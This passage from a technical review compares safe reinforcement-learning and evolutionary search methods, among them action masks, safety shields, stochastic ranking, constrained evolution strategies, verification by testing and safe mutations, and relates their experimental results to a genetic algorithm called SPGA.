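Suppose the score for "descend" is a sum of two weights, one that always counts and one that counts only when a staircase is present:

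```
                       corridor     staircase
score at the start         0         0 + 0 =  0
after many updates       −5.5     −5.5 + 0 = −5.5
```

All the updates happen in the corridor, so they change only the first weight. But the score for descending on the staircase includes that weight too. If the other 42 actions still have a score of 0, the probability of descending, which is the action that works on the staircase, drops from 1/43 (2.3%) to about 0.01%.

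Zabounidis and colleagues prove a general version for networks whose last layer computes scores as weighted sums of fixed features. Suppose all *n* actions start out equally likely, and K measures how far the updates have pushed an action down in a state the controller hasn't visited yet. The action's probability in that state is then at most e^(−K)/*n*. The proof requires that the action be worse than some valid alternative in every visited state, and that the visited and unvisited states share features. The theorem doesn't account for how features change during training in real networks.

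Without a mask, the probability of descending on a staircase in Craftax fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was usually between 50% and 100%. The final scores were much closer. The largest network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one, so training without a mask mostly delayed learning.

A genetic algorithm has no update that lowers an action's score each time it fails. A candidate that tries to descend throughout the corridor will lose its tournaments, so the survivors will tend to score "descend" below "right" there. Because they use the same weights elsewhere, they may do so on the staircase too. But if a controller always takes its highest-scoring action, selection no longer favors lowering "descend" once "right" is ahead, even by a tiny margin. One mutation may be enough to reverse a small margin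 on the staircase. PPO draws its actions at random, so it can keep lowering an action's score as long as that action could still be drawn.

SPGA is an intermediate case. Its masked controllers also sample actions at random, so selection can favor a wider margin, but the mask already excludes the failing actions. The closest parallel would be an evolved controller that samples actions without a mask, although the range of the random weights would still limit how far the score could fall.

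The opposite problem, in which a network trained with a mask performs badly without it, should carry over. Zabounidis and colleagues report that without the true mask, their masked controllers' score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax, and the same type of network fell from 1.0 to 0.3 in a simple corridor task. They don't make clear what replaced the mask in these tests. If the program used predictions from an untrained part of the network, the controllers may have been using a random mask, which could be worse than having none. Removing the mask did less damage in Huang and Ontañón's experiments, where the controllers kept 84% of their score on the smallest map and 44% on the largest.

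Training the network to predict the mask fixed most of this problem. With predicted masks, the largest network did about as well in Craftax as one trained without any mask. This training uses gradients, but the same idea could be used with evolution by training a separate predictor. Its training data could come from SPGA, since each step taken with the filter produces a state and its correct mask, and a full CartPole run has up to 3 million steps. The predictor could replace the filter only in states similar to those it was trained on.

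### Which safe action to substitute

When a filter replaces an action, several safe alternatives may be available. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, compare a fixed substitute action with one chosen by looking ahead. Dyna-Q learns a table of the expected return of each action in each state, partly from simulated experience. Jin and colleagues trained it on small grids without a filter, then changed the maps and added a filter for the test.

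In one grid, new obstacles blocked the learned route. A filter that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented collisions, but the player stood in front of the obstacle forever. In the other grid, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The same filter was ideal there because the player waited at the gate and walked through as soon as it opened.

The predictive filter steps in earlier, when the learned route is unsafe at any point in the next N steps. It then does the following:

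1. It copies the expected returns for all states within N + 1 steps.
2. It simulates moves from randomly chosen nearby states, with unsafe moves replaced, and updates the copied values.
3. It usually takes the move with the highest updated value, but occasionally a random one, and replaces that move if it is unsafe.

The table shows how many steps each method took relative to the shortest safe route, averaged over six starting cells per grid. An infinite value means the player got stuck.

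```
                         new obstacles   delayed gate
fixed substitute (stop)        ∞             1.00
predictive, N = 0              ∞             1.07
predictive, N = 1            1.06            1.06
predictive, N = 2            1.05            1.05
retrained on the new map     1.00            1.35
```

Looking one step further ahead was enough to get around the obstacles, but it increased the computation time in the first grid from about 1.2 seconds per step with N = 1 to 1.8 seconds with N = 2. In the second grid, the fixed substitute took 0.75 seconds and the predictive filter took 0.94 with N = 1. Jin and colleagues didn't test random substitutes, but they sometimes move the player at random to get it out of loops. Random safe moves could also have freed the player stuck at the obstacle, although this might have taken a long time.

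None of this depends on gradients, so it bears directly on SPGA's Knapsack task, where the backup adds a random item that fits. Suppose a knapsack has room for 10 more units of weight, each item can be used repeatedly, and these three fit:

```
item         A     B     C
weight      10     6     3
value       12     5     2
```

If a candidate keeps proposing something too heavy, the random backup fills the remaining space, adding a value of 12, 7 or 6, with an average of 8.5. A fixed rule that adds the most valuable item that fits always gives 12, while one that adds the lightest item gives 6. A fixed substitute can therefore be much better or much worse than a random one, so somebody has to choose it well for the task.

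The choice of backup also affects which candidates evolution selects. With a random backup, the same network can score 12 in one episode and 6 in the next. SPGA runs each candidate only once, so a lucky draw can decide a tournament. A good fixed rule removes this noise, but it also gives 12 to every candidate that reaches this point, however badly the candidate would have chosen. A predictive backup would have the same drawback, and it would have to plan again each time it intervened, over up to 15,000 episodes.

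Masking avoids both problems if the controller always takes its highest-scoring action. If the mask rules out a candidate's first choice, the candidate takes its next allowed choice. The substitute therefore still reflects how good the candidate is, and no random draws from a backup add noise. Jin and colleagues mention a related method from Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the controller proposes a ranked list of actions.

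## Experiments that put safety into selection

An evolutionary search can also do without a safety filter. Each candidate then acts freely, and the search counts how often it breaks the safety condition and uses the count when selecting parents. This requires no prediction of where an action leads and no set of recoverable states, only a way to recognize a violation once it has happened. The drawback is that violations do happen, because a candidate has to fail before the count shows that it is unsafe. (SPGA's penalties also affect selection, but its candidates pay for encounters with a filter that still protects them.)

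### Ranking by reward and violations

Suppose no unsafe steps are allowed, and four CartPole candidates finish an episode with these results:

```
candidate        W      X      Y      Z
reward          200    190    170     60
unsafe steps     15      2      0      0
```

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe step. The ranking then depends on the size of the penalty:

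```
penalty per step     best to worst
      0.1               W X Y Z
      1                 X W Y Z
     15                 Y X Z W
    100                 Y Z X W
```

Another approach is to reject every candidate that breaks the condition, which discards W and X and ranks Y above Z. This avoids having to choose a penalty, but selection can't use X, which earns more than Y and is nearly safe. If every candidate in the first generation breaks the condition, selection has no basis for choosing among them.

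Stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao introduced in 2000, is a compromise. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use it as follows:

1. Put the candidates in a list and compare each neighboring pair in turn, from the top down.
2. If both candidates are within the safety limit, put the one with the higher reward first.
3. Otherwise, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a chosen probability P, put the one with the higher reward first. If not, put the one with the smaller violation first.
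4. Repeat the whole sweep as many times as there are candidates.

The size of a violation is the square of the excess over the limit, so it is 225 for W, 4 for X and 0 for the other two. Here is one possible run with P = 0.4, starting from the order W X Y Z. Each entry gives the pair, the random number and the result:

```
          1st pair       2nd pair       3rd pair       new order
sweep 1   W-X .7 swap    W-Y .2 keep    Y-Z    keep    X W Y Z
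sweep 2   X-W .9 keep    W-Y .6 swap    W-Z .1 keep    X Y W Z
sweep 3   X-Y .5 swap    X-W .8 keep    W-Z .7 swap    Y X Z W
sweep 4   Y-X .3 swap    Y-Z    keep    Z-W .6 keep    X Y Z W
```

In the first comparison, 0.7 is above P, so the comparison uses violations and X moves ahead of W. In the second, 0.2 is below P, so W stays ahead of Y because W has the higher reward. Y and Z need no random number because both are safe.

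The result depends on the random numbers. From this starting order, Y finishes first 62% of the time, X 23% and W 15%. Z can never finish first because it can't overtake Y. With P = 0, the result is always Y Z X W, and with P = 1, the violations don't count.

P is easier to choose than a penalty because it doesn't depend on the units of reward and violation. Stochastic ranking also lets some controllers that break the condition reproduce, which helps if a small change to X would make it safe without losing much reward. But their children are likely to break the condition too, so letting them reproduce probably adds to the violations during the search.

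### Evolution alongside a gradient learner

Hu and colleagues built stochastic ranking into a hybrid system, Evolutionary Constrained Reinforcement Learning (ECRL). A population of controllers gathers experience, and a separate controller learns from that experience using SAC, a gradient-based method. The SAC controller regularly replaces the worst member of the population.

The experiments used five simulated robots with continuous actions (two to eight motor torques per step) and no action masks. The robots were rewarded for moving well, and their average torque over an episode had to stay at or below 0.4. This limit is much weaker than a ban on unsafe states, since a robot can exceed 0.4 at any moment and use less torque later.

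In an earlier version of the hybrid, only the gradient learner accounted for the limit, and the population was selected on reward alone. Hu and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0.00001 to 100 in the learner's reward and found no value that worked for every robot. Penalties up to 0.1 usually gave high reward and large violations, while larger ones usually gave low reward and small violations. With the larger penalties, violations sometimes fell and then rose again. They attribute this to the population, which kept filling the learner's memory with experience from controllers that ignored the limit.

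ECRL removes this conflict by ranking the population on both reward and violations. The baselines included two gradient methods designed for constraints and several versions of the earlier hybrid. After a million training steps, ECRL met the torque limit on three of the five robots, and it was the only method to do so on two of them, the hopper and the swimmer. No method met the limit on the remaining two robots, but ECRL came closest.

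ECRL combines stochastic ranking with a penalty coefficient for each controller, which it is meant to raise when torque is too high and lower otherwise. When Hu and colleagues removed either part, the results were poor on every robot except the ant. However, adjusting the coefficients may have contributed little. Average torque can't exceed 1, so with the paper's settings one update changes a coefficient by at most 0.000006. The coefficients start at random values between 0 and 1 and probably stay close to them. ECRL may therefore have benefited mostly from training with a wide range of nearly fixed penalties.

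In ECRL, the finished controller is the gradient learner, not a member of the population, so the results can't show how well stochastic ranking would work in a genetic algorithm like SPGA.

### Dispatching vehicles with discrete actions

ECRL's successor, ACERL, has no gradient learner and chooses among discrete actions, which makes it the later method most similar to SPGA. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a simulated factory, where vehicles carry goods between workstations. At each decision, the controller picks a vehicle and a rule for assigning it a job, such as "earliest due date first". The controller receives its reward only at the end, and the reward is higher the sooner the last job finishes. The average delay past the deadline must stay below 50.

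The controller must also choose only idle vehicles. The paper describes an action mask for this in RCPOM, one of the gradient-based baselines, but doesn't specify how ACERL excludes busy and broken vehicles. It probably uses a mask too. If so, ACERL combines masks with evolution as SPGA does, but uses them only to rule out impossible choices. The limit on delays affects the ranking instead. Using masks for impossible choices and ranking for average limits would make sense for SPGA too, because a filter that looks one step ahead can't enforce a limit on an episode's average.

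ACERL is an evolution strategy. In each of 128 generations, it makes 256 copies of its network with random noise added to the weights, and runs each copy for an episode. It ranks the copies by stochastic ranking and shifts the network's weights toward those of the high-ranking copies. It trains on eight recorded problems and gives more trials to those where its rewards have fallen furthest short of the best seen. Since some problems are harder than others, it compares each copy only with others that ran on the same problem.

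The table shows how often each method met the delay limit on the eight training problems and on eight new ones made by slightly changing them. The speed score runs from 0 (the slowest method in the comparison) to 1 (the fastest).

```
                           limit met, %      speed score
                          training   new    training   new
ACERL                        100      97      0.90    0.89
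RCPOM                         60      63      0.71    0.71
PPO                           58      59      0.61    0.64
earliest due date first       86      73      0.52    0.48
random dispatching rule       54      54      0.49    0.49
```

PPO and RCPOM met the limit less often than one simple rule that requires no training, and only slightly more often than picking rules at random. This is probably largely because feedback is delayed, which is less of a problem for a method that ranks whole episodes.

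An ablation experiment compares stochastic ranking with a weighted sum of reward and penalty, and with a ranking by reward alone. It also varies how the training problems are chosen. Each cell shows the percentage that met the limit on training problems and on new ones:

```
                        adaptive      equal      random
                        choice        shares     choice
stochastic ranking     100 / 97      91 / 92    94 / 93
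weighted sum            95 / 92      92 / 92    92 / 92
reward alone            93 / 93      91 / 91    87 / 82
```

With adaptive choice, ranking by reward alone met the limit 93% of the time, even though it ignored delays. Finishing all the jobs quickly tends to reduce delays, so the two goals rarely conflict here. Stochastic ranking added four to seven points, but with equal shares it made almost no difference. Most of ACERL's lead over the gradient methods therefore came from something other than how it handles the constraint. With only five random seeds, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

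The controllers were less reliable on unfamiliar problems. When the first problem was left out of training, ACERL's average delay on it was 54, above the limit, and seven of the 16 alternatives finished significantly sooner. By contrast, a filter with a correct model protects a controller even in situations that never came up in training.

The paper's mathematical analysis replaces stochastic ranking with a weighted sum, P times the reward minus (1 − P) times the violation. It then bounds the error in ACERL's estimate of the gradient of this sum. This doesn't prove that the search converges or that the finished controller meets the limit. The bound also requires extremely little noise. For just the 16,384 weights between the two hidden layers of ACERL's network, and with the other constants set to 1, the noise would have to be below about 0.000000014.

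### Rejecting violators, with a proof

Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, prove convergence for a method that rejects networks that break a limit. Like ACERL, the method improves a single network by testing noisy copies. It gives any copy that breaks a limit the worst possible score, combines the best of the others into a direction, and takes a trial step in that direction. If the step breaks a limit or doesn't improve the score by a minimum amount, the network stays unchanged and the next step is smaller.

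They prove that the step size shrinks to zero and that the search approaches a network that meets the limits. To a first approximation, no small permitted change can improve this network. "Globally convergent" means that this result holds from any starting point that nearly satisfies the limits, not that the search finds the best controller overall.

The method assumes that the objective is smooth and that estimates of it become more accurate as the steps shrink. If the method averages over episodes, halving the step size multiplies the number of episodes in the paper's formula by 16. The method also assumes that every measured violation is accurate to within a tolerance, which no finite number of episodes can ensure if the noise is unbounded. The tolerance is proportional to the step size, so the method may accept controllers that slightly violate the constraints early on.

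In experiments over ten seeds, the method likewise slightly exceeded the limits early in training, but the finished controllers met them in all five tasks. The tasks were a modified CartPole, a continuous version of a car climbing a hill, and three tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that move among hazards using continuous actions. Diouane and colleagues report higher returns than two gradient methods with adaptive penalties in three tasks. A third gradient method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), failed to stay within the limits. Their implementation also used gradients to guide the noise, so the results don't come from evolution alone.

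The limits allowed some unsafe behavior. In the modified CartPole, an episode could have a cost of up to 30 from visiting restricted states. More importantly, the method has to run a copy before it can reject it. The theorem describes the network that the search approaches, but doesn't limit how many unsafe copies the search tries on the way.

SPGA doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it replaces the whole population in every generation, whether or not the children are better. It could reject candidates that violate the constraints in its tournaments, but it would still lack the guarantee that comes from accepting only steps that bring an improvement.

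### Safer mutations and evolved costs

SPGA mutates its networks at random, but a search can also use information about violations during mutation, before selection. In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) propose safe mutations, which use the unsafe states that controllers have already visited to look for safer actions. They combine this with gradient-based learning and test it on Safety Gym, so their results concern continuous actions. The method can't prevent the first violations, because it needs examples of unsafe states.

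In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) evolve the cost function instead of the controller. Two gradient methods, CPO and a version of PPO with an adaptive penalty, kept breaking the safety condition in Safety Gym even with a limit of zero. He, Zhao and Liu attribute this to a cost that applies only inside a hazard, which gives too little warning. But when they applied a cost to every step toward a hazard, CPO became safe and lost most of its reward.

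AutoCost therefore searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. Each of its 50 candidates is a network with 41 parameters that computes a cost from the robot's distance sensors. To evaluate a candidate, AutoCost trains one controller with CPO and another with PPO, and counts the violations that remain at the end. It then alters the best five candidates with random noise or scaling to produce the next generation. If more than five reach zero violations, it chooses those with the highest reward.

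The best evolved cost penalized the robot for being close to a hazard, much as SPGA's masking penalty does. It was evolved for one robot and one task, but both methods also reached zero violations with it on other tasks and on a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO did, because CPO never learned the task there, with or without the extra cost. The abstract's claim of zero violations in all environments therefore does not hold for CPO on the four-legged robot.

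The extra safety reduced reward. Tripling the normal safety margin also eliminated violations, but with much lower reward than the evolved cost. This suggests that the evolved cost works better than a wide margin, at least among the margins that He and colleagues tried.

AutoCost's zero-violation result applies only after training. Each generation requires 100 complete training runs, many of them with cost functions that don't prevent violations. The search is practical only in a simulator, although the evolved cost function could then be used elsewhere. SPGA could use a similar outer search to set its penalties.

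### Checking the winner

None of the methods above guarantees that the selected controller is safe. One solution is to test the controller on new episodes after the search. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. Its tasks are a cart-pole and a quadrotor, both with continuous actions. In the cart-pole task, the limits cover the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation.

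They define a scenario as a starting state together with a sequence of random disturbances. The search works as follows:

1. It picks a representative set of scenarios and runs the current network on all of them.
2. It keeps the worst scenarios, judged by both reward and violations.
3. It tests pairs of altered networks on these scenarios. One network in each pair has random noise added to its weights, and the other has the same noise subtracted.
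4. It scores each network by its reward minus a penalty that grows with the violations, and moves the current network toward the better half of each pair.
5. When training ends with a network that is safe in the whole set, it tests that network on new random scenarios. If one of them reveals a failure, it adds that scenario to the set and resumes training.

Focusing on the worst scenarios saves computing time and keeps a good average from hiding a dangerous case. After a network passes, the search repeats with a wider range of starting states.

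The final test is statistical model checking. With the paper's settings, passing it means, with 99% confidence, that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A failure is either a violation or a return below a stated minimum. A simple version of such a test would require the controller to pass 459 random scenarios in a row, because a controller that fails 1% of the time has just under a 1% chance of passing them all.

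This certifies much less than a correct filter does. As with a probabilistic shield, the 1% applies to each episode, so the risk adds up over many episodes. The result covers only episodes of the tested length, with starting states and disturbances drawn from the same distribution as in the test. It applies only to the finished network, not to the candidates the search tried earlier. Repeating the test after each round of training gives bad networks more chances to pass by luck, unless the confidence level accounts for the repeated tests.

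Cao and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, with between 2 and 32 nodes in each of two hidden layers, and at two control rates. They compared evolution with SAC using an adaptive penalty. In some versions, the network only corrects the output of a fixed controller designed from an approximate model. The table shows how many of the five networks passed:

```
                                   cart-pole         quadrotor
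                                 50 Hz  100 Hz     50 Hz  100 Hz
evolution                          5      5          3      4
evolution + fixed controller       5      5          5      5
SAC                                0      1          0      0
SAC + fixed controller             3      2          0      0
```

Evolution was clearly more reliable, even though SAC's test was easier, covering only safety and the original range of starting states. But evolution used far more computing power. It took 1 to 4 hours on the cart-pole and sometimes more than 10 on the quadrotor, using up to 1,000 processor cores, while SAC took about 3 hours on one core. Evolution also resumed training after a failed test, which the SAC baselines apparently didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from evolution itself.

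Cao and colleagues then tried the best verified controller of each type on real machines. The purely evolved controllers stabilized the cart-pole and flew the quadrotor through its waypoints at both control rates. The evolved controllers with a fixed part had done best in simulation, but on the real quadrotor they crashed at both rates. Cao and colleagues blame the fixed part, which relied on a model that didn't match the real machine. In a more detailed simulation where the mismatch was small, these controllers did better than the purely evolved ones. The statistical result applies only to the simulator, so the crashes don't contradict it.

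Relying on a simulator also weakens the main advantage of leaving out the filter, which is that these methods don't need a model to predict unsafe actions. A simulator is itself a model of the machine, and most of these methods train in one, where violations are harmless. Without it, every violation during the search would happen on the real machine.

The final check doesn't depend on continuous actions, so it would work for SPGA's controllers too. Robinette and colleagues already ran 500 test episodes per controller, enough for the same 99% confidence if none contained a violation. But their rounded percentages of safe steps don't show which controllers would have passed.

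## Benchmarks that count unsafe trials during the search

If a failed trial breaks the machine and nobody has a model good enough to build a filter that protects every candidate, the search has to predict from earlier trials which new candidates are safe to test. Ranking candidates by their violations isn't enough, because the violations have to happen first. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on mathematical test functions, where the newest evolutionary methods avoid nearly all failures. But those methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold for controllers with discrete actions.

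### Safe optimization problems

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, define a safe optimization problem as one where an algorithm searches for the highest score, but some trials cause irrevocable losses. Each trial measures a safety function, and a candidate is unsafe if its value is below a threshold h. The search usually starts from a few candidates known to be safe, called safe seeds. Both the total number of trials and the number of unsafe trials are limited, and the limit on unsafe trials is called the safety budget.

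For a CartPole controller, a trial would be one episode. The safety function could be the smallest distance between the cart and its limit during the episode, with h = 0. This gives the search more information than SPGA's true-or-false test, because it distinguishes a controller that stays 30 centimeters clear from one that stays 1 centimeter clear. Most of the methods below need such a margin.

The budget for unsafe trials depends on the application. Kim and colleagues give the example of a search for electrical stimulation settings for rats with spinal cord injuries, where no unsafe trial was acceptable. Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) suggest in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* that the budget in robotics could be the number of identical robots available.

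A budget of zero failures is very hard to meet. The shortest SPGA run takes 900 episodes. If each episode had an independent 1% chance of failure, the run would have about a 0.01% chance of finishing without one. For a 90% chance, the failure rate would have to be about one in 8,500 episodes.

### Mutants of a safe controller

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that an arbitrary mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe. For example, a robot that learned to walk in simulation may need to evolve further on a real floor, but any mutated copy of its controller could make it fall and damage itself. In some robotics tasks, most mutations ruin the behavior.

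Lehman doubts that anyone can solve this without human oversight. Somebody has to supply an accurate model that identifies catastrophes, labeled examples of every cause of danger, or supervision during the trials. He suggests using human interventions to train a model that blocks unsafe actions. This learned safety filter would lack the guarantee of a proven one.

*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2011) studies how failures affect the search. In its model, a candidate whose fitness is below a threshold is lethal. The algorithm removes it, which permanently shrinks the population by one. Allmendinger and Knowles note that when the candidates are control programs uploaded to real machines, aggressive exploration destroys expensive hardware and leaves fewer machines for parallel tests. If 5% of trials were lethal and each machine ran one trial per generation,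 a fleet of 30 would shrink to about six in 30 generations.

Their algorithms kept lethal candidates out of the population but couldn't predict which ones would be lethal. Kaji, Ikeda and Kita had proposed a simple predictor in 2009, called violation avoidance, which rejects a child and generates another if the most similar candidate tested so far was unsafe. According to Kim and colleagues, evolutionary researchers then largely stopped working on the subject, while machine learning researchers took it up from 2015.

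### The 2022 benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared six algorithms. The first was an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety, and the second was the same algorithm with violation avoidance added. The other four used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at untested points, with a confidence interval for each prediction.

Two of these four, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, also use a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change with distance. They treat a new point as safe if some point already in the safe set satisfies

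```
lower confidence bound at the safe point − L × distance ≥ h
```

If the lower bound is 0.3 above the threshold and L is 0.5, every point within a distance of 0.6 counts as safe. The modified versions of both algorithms require only that the lower confidence bound at the new point itself be at least h, and don't use L.

The test functions had two inputs, each between −5 and 5. A run had 100 trials with slightly noisy measurements, and each setting had 20 runs. The score was also the safety function, so a candidate was unsafe whenever its score was too low.

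The first function, the sphere, has a single peak, and the threshold made 95% of the search space unsafe. The remaining safe area is a disc with a radius of about 1.3. The algorithms generally progressed faster when they started with ten seeds instead of two. The extra seeds also reduced unsafe trials for the Gaussian process methods, except Safe-UCB, because these methods could build a better model. But the evolutionary algorithms had more unsafe trials, because their population size equaled the number of seeds, so more seeds also meant more exploration.

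The second function, Styblinski–Tang, has four peaks. Their approximate heights are:

```
                    first input     first input
                     negative        positive
second positive         64              50
second negative         78              64
```

The three highest peaks share one connected safe region with the lower of two thresholds, but unsafe regions separate all four peaks with the higher one. When the seeds were all near the lowest peak, no algorithm escaped it. When they were near one of the middle peaks, only modified Safe-UCB found anything better, and only with the lower threshold. It also made many unsafe trials.

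With ten seeds divided between the two middle peaks, both evolutionary algorithms could find the highest peak, even when it was isolated. Kim and colleagues attribute this to having information about different safe regions. Crossover may explain it more specifically. A child that takes its negative first input from one middle peak and its negative second input from the other starts near the highest peak, without crossing the unsafe ground in between, while the opposite combination produces a child near the lowest peak.

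This works because the function is a sum of two terms, one per input. Neural networks don't have this structure. In *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Bodnar, Day and Lió (2020) crossed ten pairs of controllers for a simulated four-legged robot by exchanging nodes. The children regularly scored less than 40% of their better parent's reward.

On Styblinski–Tang, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB barely improved on their seeds. They used the steepest slope anywhere in the search space as L, and near the edges this function changes by more than 170 per unit of distance. With an L that large, they could treat only points within 0.1 of a point 17 above the threshold as safe. Overall, the evolutionary algorithms found better candidates than the Gaussian process methods as the threshold rose, but made more unsafe trials than any of those methods except modified Safe-UCB.

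The ranking of the algorithms changed when the budget was zero and the first unsafe trial ended the run. On the sphere, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still converged efficiently, but they had the advantage of an L calculated from the true function, which nobody would have in practice. On Styblinski–Tang, the modified Gaussian process methods did best, and violation avoidance did very badly because its first unsafe trial came early.

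Violation avoidance can't help when the budget allows no unsafe trials. Until the first failure, every tested candidate is safe, so the one nearest to a new candidate is always safe and the method rejects nothing. It therefore behaves exactly like the algorithm that ignores safety until the run is over. With an unlimited budget, it usually made slightly fewer unsafe trials than that algorithm.

Kim and colleagues don't consider evolutionary algorithms safe in general, but they conclude that the algorithm that ignored safety "did not perform that badly". A large part of the reason is that the same function measured both score and safety, so selecting for a high score also moved the population away from danger. In CartPole, balancing the pole and staying within the track are separate requirements, so an algorithm that ignored safety would probably do worse.

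Seeds should matter for controllers too. A genetic algorithm that starts from random networks, as SPGA does, could use up a small budget in its first generation. Seeds could instead be hand-designed controllers or ones evolved in a simulator, but the crashes of Cao's verified quadrotor controllers show that passing a test in simulation doesn't make a controller safe on the real machine. Poor seeds can also keep a search from finding better candidates. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a search with a badly chosen initial safe set and cautious settings may settle for the best candidate in the region it has explored.

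The ranking of the algorithms is less likely to hold for CartPole, where the search covers a network's 96 weights instead of two inputs. Kim's Gaussian process methods worked on a grid of 500 × 500 points, and a grid over 96 weights would be impossibly large. Uchida and colleagues found that the computation needed for SafeOpt and modified SafeOpt rose steeply even between two and five inputs.

### Screening candidates with a model

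Uchida and colleagues therefore built a safe version of CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts, stretches and rotates it toward the better ones. Safe CMA-ES screens every candidate before testing it:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the safety measurements from the last five generations. This serves as a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of the real trial.
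2. It takes the steepest slope in this model as an estimate of L, and increases it if data are scarce or recent candidates were unsafe.
3. It draws a safe zone around each recent safe candidate, with a radius equal to the safety margin divided by L.
4. If a new candidate lies outside every zone, it moves the candidate to the edge of the nearest one.

The search starts at the best seed, with a spread small enough that about 90% of the first candidates should need no correction.

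In one set of tests, half of the search space was unsafe. With five inputs, over 75% of runs had no unsafe trial. With 20 inputs, unsafe trials occurred early on two of the four functions, probably because the surrogate had too little data. In another set, one input had to stay below a limit, and the median number of unsafe trials was zero on every function. Almost half of the runs could still have had unsafe trials, which matters if even one is unacceptable. Avoiding unsafe trials also slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many trials on one function.

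*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe ASNG, the newest of these methods, whose candidates are strings of bits. It keeps a probability for each bit, draws two strings per round and shifts the probabilities toward the better one. It estimates L as the largest change in safety that its surrogate predicts from flipping one bit. If L is 1, a string with a safety margin of 3 has a safe zone of up to three flips.

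The experiments used strings of 10, 25 and 50 bits, with 25 runs per setting. In one experiment, the safety limit capped the number of 1s in the last quarter of the string, although each 1 there could raise the score. Safe ASNG found the best safe string. The two alternatives, violation avoidance and a ranking that always put safe candidates first, generally reached the cutoff of 100 unsafe trials. This is direct evidence that ranking candidates by violations doesn't prevent unsafe trials, even when the search starts from ten safe seeds.

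These tests suited the surrogate unusually well. Both safety functions counted the 1s in part of the string, so flipping any bit in that part changed safety by exactly 1, which the surrogate could represent perfectly. The trial limits were also high. With 10 bits, the limit of 2,000 trials exceeded the 1,024 possible strings. With 50 bits, the limit was 250,000 trials, far too many for most real machines.

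A string of bits could encode a controller, such as a network whose weights are all 0 or 1, or a table with one action per cell of the frozen lake. But if flipping one bit can send the player into a hole, the true L is larger than the safety margin, and the safe zone contains only the controller already tested. Safe ASNG avoids getting stuck by capping its estimate of L so that the neighbors of at least one tested string always count as safe. The cap therefore overrides the estimate when the estimate would leave no untested string in the safe zone.

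Networks with ordinary weights have a related problem when their actions are discrete. If the network always takes its highest-scoring action, an arbitrarily small change in a weight can switch a move from down to right and turn a safe crossing into a fall. The safety function jumps at that point, so no L exists. Uchida and colleagues' safe CMA-ES paper leaves such functions to future work. If the network samples its actions instead, the probability of a fall changes smoothly with the weights. But each trial then has a random outcome, and both methods assume measurements without noise. An approximate L may still be useful in CartPole, where one different push changes the cart's path only slightly at first.

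Methods with formal guarantees don't avoid the problem. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) explains that safe Bayesian optimization, the family that includes SafeOpt, relies on assumptions about how regular the score, the safety functions and the noise are. The algorithm it proposes has a deterministic guarantee, but that guarantee also requires a Lipschitz assumption.

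### What "safe mutation" means

A simpler precaution is to make smaller mutations. Suppose a CartPole controller stays 0.3 meters clear of the limit, and L is 0.5 meters per unit of distance between weight arrays, so any network within 0.6 units of it is safe. If weights range from −1 to 1, SPGA's mutation, which replaces about 19 of the 96 weights, moves a network by about 3.6 units. Random noise added to all 96 weights would need a standard deviation of about 0.06 to typically move it by about 0.6 units.

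Changing one weight can affect a network's outputs much more than changing another by the same amount. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) adjust for this. They call a mutation safe if it keeps the child's outputs close to its parent's, whether or not the child avoids unsafe states. The safe mutations of Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli are meant to avoid unsafe states, and they use unsafe states from earlier trials to do so.

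One version records the states that the parent visited, picks a random direction for the mutation, and adjusts its size until the outputs in those states change by a chosen amount. Another uses gradients to measure how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and divides each random change by that sensitivity:

```
                                  weight 1    weight 2
sensitivity of the outputs          10           0.1
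random change                        0.05        0.05
  effect on the outputs              0.5         0.005
change divided by sensitivity        0.005       0.5
  effect on the outputs              0.05        0.05
```

Neither version needs extra episodes, which is an advantage if every episode is risky. Lehman and colleagues tested the method on a maze with four discrete moves, using a network of 25,805 weights. Two gradient versions solved it consistently in far fewer trials than ordinary mutation. The version that only adjusts the overall size did poorly in another maze. The mazes had walls but no hazards, so these experiments did not measure safety.

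Bodnar and colleagues used one of the gradient versions on the four-legged robot. In one example, ordinary mutation produced a child with a reward of −187, while the sensitivity-based mutation produced one with 5,496, about 600 more than its parent. For ten randomly chosen parents, most children of ordinary mutation had rewards near or below zero. A robot whose reward collapses may well have fallen, but low reward is only indirect evidence about safety. The robot's actions were also continuous rather than discrete.

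With discrete actions, a small change in the outputs can switch the action if the two highest scores are close. The method also compares parent and child only in states the parent visited, so after one different action, the child may reach states where the two were never compared. If the parent already passes close to a hazard, a child that behaves like it will too.

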